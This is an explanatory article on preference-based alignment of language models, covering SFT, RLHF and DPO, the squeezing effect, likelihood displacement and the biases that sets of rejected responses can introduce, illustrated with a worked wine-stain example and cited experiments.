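# Whether negative examples are needed in preference-based alignment of language models

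## What are positive and negative examples in preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, collect judgements about which responses to a prompt are better, and adjust the model to produce more of the better kind. A positive example is a response that training makes more likely, and a negative example is one that training makes less likely, usually because a person, a second model or a checking program judged it worse than an alternative. Many standard methods use both, but some researchers hold that positive examples are enough and that negative examples introduce their own biases.

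### The model and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives each possible next token a probability. The product of these along a whole response is the probability of that response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training changes:

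$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Suppose someone asks a model, "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?" Response A advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and soaking the shirt in detergent. Response B advises putting the shirt straight in the dryer, where the heat tends to set the stain. The model gives some probability to A, some to B, and the rest to an enormous number of other texts, not all of which are answers. For example, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an untuned model that continues a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany.

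The simplest way to favour A is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the likelihood of given responses to given prompts. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss falls as A becomes more probable. B appears nowhere in it. OpenAI built the first stage of its InstructGPT models this way, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe: contractors wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and nobody wrote a bad answer to set beside each good one.

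### Preference pairs and reward models

Picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. A preference pair records such a choice as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose". In the laundry case, A is chosen and B is rejected.

To turn picks into something a computer can optimise, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

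$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, judges should pick A about 88 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 10, or −10 and −12, give the same figure.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model. After the SFT stage, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several of the model's outputs for each prompt, in a dataset of 33,000 prompts. They then fitted a reward model, a second network that outputs a score, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the resulting pairs. In the last stage the language model wrote fresh responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The usual objective for that last stage is

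$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

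This pipeline uses bad responses twice. The rejected response, B, helps fit the reward model. Later, when the language model writes something that scores below average, the algorithm lowers the probability of that text. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but this comparison doesn't isolate the value of rejected responses, because the smaller model was also trained on the demonstrations.

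### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The RLHF objective has a known exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$, so that everything sums to one. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability of a response under the model divided by its probability under the reference model. Rearranging the solution then gives the score in terms of the model:

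$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\rho(y)+\log Z(x)\big)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and A and B answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The result is the DPO loss, which for a single preference pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

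Training minimises the average of this over a dataset of pairs. $\rho(y_w)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the chosen response, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the corresponding factor for the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training multiplies A's probability by 1.5 and halves B's, the ratio of the two factors is 3 and the loss drops to 0.64. The loss would drop to the same value if A's probability had halved and B's had fallen to a sixth of its starting value.

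A loss of this kind is contrastive, meaning that it raises the likelihood of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. A negative update is the part of a training step that explicitly lowers a response's likelihood. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes the rejected response in DPO as identifying "a direction to move away from". DPO is still in regular use. *Jais 2* (2026), for example, describes a family of Arabic-centred open models trained with it on more than 200,000 pairs.

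### What "without negatives" can mean

People who say that they train without negative examples may mean any of three things.

1. Nobody ever collected a rejected response. Contractors write good laundry advice, the model trains on it, and B never exists.
2. The developers used rejected responses to find the good ones and then threw them away. Someone compares A with B, keeps A and deletes B.
3. The developers have rejected responses, and may even leave them in the training text, but nothing in the loss explicitly lowers their probability.

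*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) kept failed attempts in the data used to train a model to repair software. A critic model marked the wrong steps in those attempts. The model being trained still read these steps, but the loss skipped them, so the model could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. This raised the share of repaired bugs on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by 3.7%, while discarding failed attempts raised it by 2.4%.

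Rejected responses can also set the size of a positive update. The method in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) samples a group of answers, compares each with the group's average reward, and updates only on those above the average. Failed answers still lower that average, which makes the remaining updates larger. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 if a quarter of its group is correct, and 0.25 if three quarters are.

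"Positive-only training" will mean training without explicit negative updates, regardless of what happened to the rejected responses. The word "explicit" is needed because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others, even under plain SFT. Xu and Fang (2026) call this an implicit negative gradient in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*. No method avoids it, and the dispute is about whether to add an explicit negative gradient.

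These distinctions matter for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which ranks every response but trains only on the best. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge ranks them, and the developers run ordinary SFT on the top one or few. If the model writes ten answers to the wine question and the developers keep only the best, A, the training loss contains A alone. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing algebraically. Giving accepted responses a weight of one and rejected responses a weight of zero reduces the objective to maximum likelihood on the accepted ones.

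Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is positive-only because it involves no negative update. But it still uses rejected responses, since the model wrote nine of them and the judge had to rank them below response A. If the judge was a reward model, it had probably learned to rank from preference pairs, which also include rejected responses. A good result for this method is evidence that a model can do without negative updates, but not that developers can do without bad responses.

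### Where the responses come from

On-policy responses come from the current model during training, while offline responses are fixed before training begins. The PPO stage of RLHF is on-policy. DPO in its original form is offline. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model generates two responses per prompt, people label them, and DPO trains the model on that fixed set.

Lambert notes that work on preference tuning often uses "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint just after SFT. Some offline data comes from other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

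The effect of using negatives is easy to confuse with the effect of where the responses come from. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that methods which sample on-policy or lower the probability of some responses generally beat offline maximum likelihood. If a method that does both beats offline SFT, the improvement may therefore come from the fresh samples rather than the negative updates.

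### "Chosen" means better than the other one

"Chosen" means only that a response won a comparison. Both answers to the wine question could be bad, and "scrub it with bleach and wash it hot" might still be preferred to the answer that suggests the dryer. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) include the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so poor that picking a winner is pointless. Annotators could also mark a response as slightly better, better or much better, but the DPO loss above doesn't use the degree of preference.

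The preferred response in a pair can still be a bad one. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a check of 2,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human comparisons between assistant responses. A judge model tagged 194 of the pairs (about 9.7%) as harmful, but found a mismatch in the ranking in only 18. A language model's tags are rough evidence, but the gap between the two counts is wide. It suggests that the annotators mostly ranked the responses sensibly, even though a fair number of the winners were things an assistant shouldn't write.

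SFT on chosen responses copies their flaws. Contrastive training also depends on the absolute quality of the responses, though supposedly less, since it learns from the difference between chosen and rejected ones. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar score gaps but different levels, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Models trained with DPO on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better over all benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

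### The question

Given the same starting model, the same prompts and one set of judged responses from the same source, does a loss that raises the probability of selected responses and lowers the probability of rejected ones produce a better model than a loss that only raises the probability of selected ones? "Better" might mean more helpful, more often correct or less harmful, and the answer may differ for each.

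The case for negative updates is that a model may already give high probability to a bad answer, and training on good answers alone lowers that probability only as a side effect. If the model often recommends the dryer, a negative update directly reduces the probability of that recommendation.

One argument against negative examples is that there are too many wrong answers for a few samples to cover, as Xu and Fang argue for mathematics, so making a handful less likely may do little about the rest. Another is that any collection of bad answers has accidental features. If the rejected laundry advice happens to be shorter than the chosen advice, the model may just learn to write longer answers.

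## How does a rejected response change the model?

A negative update on the dryer advice makes that advice less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, some other text becomes more likely, but the rejected response doesn't specify which. That depends on which answers were already likely and on how much the chosen and rejected responses have in common.

### The two halves of a DPO step

The gradient of a quantity is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases it fastest. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For one preference pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, with $u=\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]$.

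The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the model's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$. The chain rule then gives the direction of the step, which Rafailov and colleagues derived in their appendix:

$$-\nabla\ell_{\text{DPO}}=\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}_{\text{raises the chosen response}}\;-\;\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{lowers the rejected response}}$$

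The positive half of the gradient is the SFT gradient on the chosen response, and the negative half is the SFT gradient on the rejected response with the sign reversed. Both halves have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$.

That weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks slowly as training separates the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.05 and halves only when $\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)$ reaches about 59,000. Over a 100-token response, the ratio reaches that value if it grows by about 12% at each token.

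### Four answers to one question

Suppose the model can give only four answers to the wine question. A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. C, the most likely answer, recommends bleach, and D recommends pouring white wine on the stain. The model gives each answer a raw score called a logit. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

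The gradient of A's log-probability is one minus A's probability for A's own logit, and the negative of that answer's probability for every other logit. A step of size one adds 0.90 to A's logit and subtracts 0.05 from B's, 0.60 from C's and 0.25 from D's. A step of the same size that lowers B's log-probability reverses the signs, so it subtracts 0.95 from B's logit and adds 0.10 to A's, 0.60 to C's and 0.25 to D's.

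| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| Raise A only | 0.301 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.238 |
| Lower B only | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.708 | 0.208 |
| Both | 0.238 | 0.016 | 0.526 | 0.219 |

Raising A works, and nearly all of A's gain comes from C. But B's logit drops so little that B ends up slightly more likely than before. Training on the good answer has made the dryer advice more common, at least for now. (Enough further steps on A would drive everything else towards zero.)

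Lowering B also works in that B loses three quarters of its probability, but the bleach advice gains the most, at 0.108. Only about a third of that gain comes from B. The rest comes from D and from A, the answer the annotators chose.

When the two updates are applied together, their side effects cancel, so A's logit rises by one, B's falls by one, and the other two don't change. A's probability ends a little lower than it would without the negative update, at 0.238 instead of 0.301, but B's ends at 0.016 instead of 0.058.

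### The squeezing effect

Repeating the negative update on B alone makes the result worse. After two steps, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.043, 0.003, 0.810 and 0.144, so B can hardly fall further. A third step lowers B by only 0.2 percentage points, but it raises C by 8.5 points and halves A to 0.022.

The push on an answer's own logit is one minus the answer's probability, so it fades as training raises the preferred answer A towards certainty, but grows towards its full size as training lowers the probability of the rejected answer B towards zero. The other logits keep moving too. In DPO, only the shared weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ eventually limits the push on B. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many methods of lowering likelihoods, both in DPO and in efforts to make models forget things, reverse the sign of an ordinary training step and so lack the convergence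 guarantees of ordinary training.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. For a single softmax choice, they show that a negative update always lowers the probability of its target and always raises that of the most likely remaining option. They also find that other likely options tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is generally stronger when a few options already hold most of the probability, as is usual in a pretrained model, and when the target was initially improbable.

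A negative update does much less harm when the answer it lowers is probable. If the step lowers C instead of B, the four answers end at 0.125, 0.059, 0.454 and 0.362, so the chosen response gains without any positive update. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the squeezing effect in plain logistic regression and found that it became extreme when the target of the negative update already had a low probability. The trouble therefore comes from negative updates on responses the model would hardly ever write.

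This is one reason the source of the data matters. Both responses in an offline pair may be improbable under the model being trained, whereas an on-policy rejected response is one that the model itself generated.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, a public set in which GPT-4 rated several models' answers to the same prompts. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of each, and various other sentences. Nearly all of these became less likely. Rejected responses lost probability faster than their paraphrases, while chosen responses lost it more slowly than theirs.

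To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. Within eight passes through the data, DPO raised the average log-probability of these top tokens from −113 to −63. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. DPO had mostly strengthened the tokens that were already most likely, which were not necessarily good ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could be why some models start repeating phrases after long preference training.

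They also tested the explanation. If the damage comes from lowering the probability of responses that are already improbable, making the rejected responses more probable first should help. So they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, and then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but many rejected responses were reasonable answers, so the extra SFT may have helped just by training the model on more good text.

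The effect isn't specific to DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability in reinforcement learning, where failed answers receive negative updates.

### Why the chosen response can fall anyway

With four separate logits, the full DPO update always raises A. In real training runs the chosen response often falls all the same.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) list three ways DPO can lower its loss: the chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls, both rise but the chosen one's rises more, or both fall but the rejected one's falls more. In the four-answer example, lowering B alone widens the gap between the log-ratios by 1.05, and raising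 A alone widens it by 0.95. Lowering B alone therefore reduces the DPO loss slightly more, even though raising A alone triples A's probability and lowering B alone cuts it to 0.072.

Which of the three happens depends on how the responses share parameters. A real network has no separate dial for each response, so a change that lowers B also moves A. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Then

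$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size times the shared weight, $\|g\|^2$ is the squared length of a gradient, and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way.

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$. The gap grows by 3 and the loss falls, but both responses become less likely. If the lengths are swapped, both responses become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe. With separate logits, the expression in the first bracket is $1-\pi(A)+\pi(B)$, which can't be negative.

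Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a dataset of summaries, the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall.

They also ran a small experiment that shows where the overlap comes from. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When they were "Positive sentiment" or "Negative sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when "based on my judgement" was added to both responses.

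At the word where the responses differ, training makes the preferred word more likely and the rejected word less likely, as intended. At the shared words that follow, such as "judgement", the positive half of the update raises the word's probability in the preferred response, and the negative half lowers it in the rejected one. These effects almost cancel because the two contexts are nearly identical. But a less certain prediction produces a larger gradient, so if the model was less sure of "judgement" after the rejected word, the net effect is to lower its probability. The longer the shared ending, the more of these small losses add up.

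### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual name for this phenomenon, likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both go down. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

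Earlier explanations had pointed to shared text, large datasets or models that were too small. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per pair of answers.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Other tokens that rose |
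|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

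The table gives the largest fall between any two points in training, not the change from start to finish. According to the paper's appendix, the chosen token ended more likely than it began in four of the six rows. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the jump in "Yes" came within the first five steps, and by step 25 the probability had mostly moved to "no" with a space in front of it. So the single-token results show that a preference update can push a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but not that the model usually stays there.

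The result for "Yes" can be explained by how the network computes logits. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list for each possible next token, the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. One effect of a DPO step is to shift the hidden embedding by the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This shift changes every token's logit by the inner product of that token's unembedding with this difference.

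In an invented example, each token has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for casualness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes the refusal they share and leaves (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "No" is the less emphatic denial. A step of size one along this vector adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 2 from that of "Never" and leaves that of "No" unchanged. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they end at about 0.52, 0.01 and 0.48.

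A real training step also changes the unembeddings, and this change favours the chosen token, so the token's probability doesn't have to fall. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can never become less likely if the hidden embedding stays fixed and the only training data is a single pair of one-token answers. Ren and Sutherland analysed squeezing in this same setting. The negative update still squeezes probability towards the top answer, but the positive update more than offsets the effect on the chosen token, as in the last row of the four-answer table. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain displacement. It is clearer to use "squeezing" for what a negative update does to the other options and "displacement" for what happens to the chosen response when both updates act, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*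 (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

#### A score for risky pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues turned the theory into a score that developers can compute before training. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

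Like Yuan and colleagues' condition, the score compares an inner product with a squared length. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response.

To test whether the score predicts displacement, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Ordering the groups by score and by displacement gave the same result, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, despite what the sentiment experiment might suggest. Displacement depends instead on how similar the responses are in the network's internal representation. Length also matters, since the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs.

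#### Safety training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues' attempt to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more, although developers had already trained both models to be fairly safe. The researchers took several hundred unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each from the model being trained, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They then trained the model with DPO, marking refusals as preferred over non-refusals and using a reward model to break ties.

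Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded compliance over refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never". The rejected responses also came from the models themselves, so the low starting probability that makes squeezing severe is a less likely cause here.

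Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped whether they trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates rose when they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. That left fewer than 20 pairs per model, so filtering changed the amount of training as well as its content. They found no likelihood displacement when they trained on human-labelled pairs that each contained one refusal and one non-refusal, but they used a learning rate five times lower. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

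### How common it is, and when it does harm

Later work has found displacement in many other settings. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) saw average likelihoods fall on test data as well as on training data. In Llama 3-8B after SFT, they also found that the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses had a positive inner product in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. A positive inner product is necessary but not sufficient for the chosen response's likelihood to fall, so at most 71.4% of these pairs are at risk from their own update. Some pairs contain very similar responses. In one, both responses are "Female", so the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel completely.

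*ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that handle images and text. The likelihood of the chosen response rose briefly early in training and then declined, so the problem might not show up in a short run. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

Whether displacement does harm depends on where the probability goes. If "blot the stain and rinse it" loses some probability to "dab the stain, then rinse it", the advice is just as good. Many questions have a large number of good answers, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. On a maths problem, only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement moves probability to wrong ones. Safety training on pairs of similar responses is risky for a different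 reason. Many refusals are acceptable, but the update can make refusals of every kind less likely.

Training should sometimes lower the probability of the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and a dataset whose chosen responses are worth 8 and rejected ones 6. Making the chosen responses more likely would make this model worse. The situation is realistic, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another case, in which a response wins some comparisons and loses others. DPO makes such a response more likely only if its true win rate is higher than the one the model currently implies. If the response wins 60% of its comparisons and the model implies 75%, DPO corrects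 the model by lowering the response's probability.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether a model performs better when it keeps the likelihood of chosen responses high. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses, and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other systems on 433 prompts. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen responses nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected ones reliably led to more wins. For DPO, very wide gaps after the first 1,000 steps were associated with worse results. Models that kept the likelihood of chosen responses very high were better at recalling facts, while those with a slightly lower likelihood gave more varied outputs and better answers to new prompts.

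The likelihood of the chosen response is a poor gauge of damage on its own. Shi and colleagues suggest also tracking the ten most likely tokens at each position. If the chosen response becomes less likely while these tokens become more equal in probability, the model is probably just becoming more varied. If one or two of them start to dominate, probability is moving to text that nobody chose. If the ten together lose probability, the outputs become more random and sometimes switch language in the middle of an answer.

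## What biases can a set of negative examples introduce?

Likelihood displacement comes from the way a contrastive loss moves probability. Defenders of positive-only training also object to the data. Their argument has four premises:

1. Bad responses vastly outnumber good ones, so a few sampled failures cover little of what the model should avoid.
2. Rejected responses share the habits of whatever wrote them, and the model learns to avoid those habits.
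3. Chosen and rejected responses differ in irrelevant ways, such as length, and a contrastive loss amplifies the difference.
4. Some rejected responses are good, or contain mostly correct steps, and the loss punishes them whole.

All four things happen. But they only count in favour of positive-only training where throwing out the rejected responses would solve the problem.

### A few failures out of very many

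On a hard competition problem, most of a model's answers may be wrong for different reasons, such as an arithmetic slip, a misread question or an unsuitable strategy. Xu and Fang point out that a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives all of these the same score, so training penalizes a near miss as much as nonsense. They also call the space of wrong answers "combinatorially vast". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes nearly the opposite claim, that errors are "discrete and enumerable" while correct responses are not.

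Sampling finds mistakes in proportion to how often the model makes them, so a handful of on-policy failures can cover much of the probability of failing, even though they are a tiny share of all possible failures. If a model recommends the dryer in 20% of its answers, a batch of eight answers will include that advice 83% of the time. A mistake it makes once in a thousand answers will turn up in fewer than 1% of batches. Few users will see that mistake either, but it still matters if it is dangerous. Negative updates also affect text that wasn't sampled, as Ren and Sutherland found with paraphrases.

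This reply doesn't work for offline data, where the rejected responses may be ones the model would never write. It is also weak when the model's mistakes vary so much that a hundred samples give a hundred different wrong answers. This can happen in hard mathematics, where Xu and Fang's premise is most convincing.

Collecting more negatives doesn't necessarily improve coverage. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend music, books and games, using the item a user picked next as the chosen response and several other items as rejected ones. Extra negatives helped at first, but past a certain number, accuracy dropped sharply even though the training loss kept falling. The model already ranked most negatives far below the right item, and these easy cases dominated the average gradient. Meanwhile, the share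 of negatives it ranked level with or above the right item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

Hu and colleagues still used negatives, and trained on the ones the model rates above the chosen item. If no negative is rated that high, their method sorts the negatives into three clusters by likelihood and uses the most likely cluster. This prevented the collapse on all three datasets, which suggests that the problem was the choice of negatives.

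### Learning to avoid a source

Suppose a developer trains a small model with DPO, using good laundry advice from a large commercial model as the positive examples and bad advice from the small model as the negative ones. If the large model opens with a one-line summary and the small one rambles, DPO can lower its loss by favouring opening summaries, without the small model learning anything about heat and stains. The Olmo 3 pairs also combine responses from a large model with responses from a small one.

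Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how much the source matters for safety. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only how they built the pairs. They then tried to provoke harmful answers with 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The table gives two measures of how often these attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B: the share of answers that GPT-4o judged fully harmful, and the share without a stock refusal phrase.

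| Chosen response | Rejected response | Success, GPT-4o judge | Success, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Best of 11 models' | Worst of 11 models' | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 0.16 | 0.43 |

With GPT-4o as judge, pairs drawn entirely from the model itself gave the lowest attack success for all six models. But the gap between 0.56 and 0.16 overstates the effect of the source, because GPT-4o's response was automatically the chosen one in the first row, while a reward model picked the best and worst responses in the other two. Comparing 0.30 with 0.16 is fairer, but the result depends on the measure. When attack success was measured by refusal phrases, the pool of eleven models did at least as well as self-generated pairs for every model.

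The evidence that the mismatched pairs offered a shortcut is better. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within the first few steps. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the shortcut. They took pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, which gave an attack success of 0.51, and removed one difference at a time. Matching average length gave 0.49, stripping formatting artefacts gave 0.60, and matching relevance to the prompt gave 0.53. Scores on general benchmarks hardly depended on where the responses came from.

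A developer can avoid most of this bias by sampling both responses from the same model. On-policy negatives are also less prone to the squeezing effect. Even then, the worst of ten samples might simply be an unfinished answer, and a model that already finishes nine answers in ten learns little from training against it.

Wang and colleagues did not train a model on GPT-4o's responses alone, so the harm may have come from copying GPT-4o's style. In that case, positive-only training would have the same problem.

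### Length, format and other shortcuts

DPO can turn a mild preference among judges into near certainty in the trained model. It scores a response as $\beta\log\rho(y)$ plus a constant, so if a feature adds $c$ to the log-odds that judges pick a response, a fully trained model multiplies its odds of using that feature by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $c=0.7$, judges pick the response that has the feature 67% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 1,100, so a model that used the feature half the time before training would use it 99.9% of the time afterward. Reinforcement learning against a reward model has the same solution, so it can amplify preferences in the same way.

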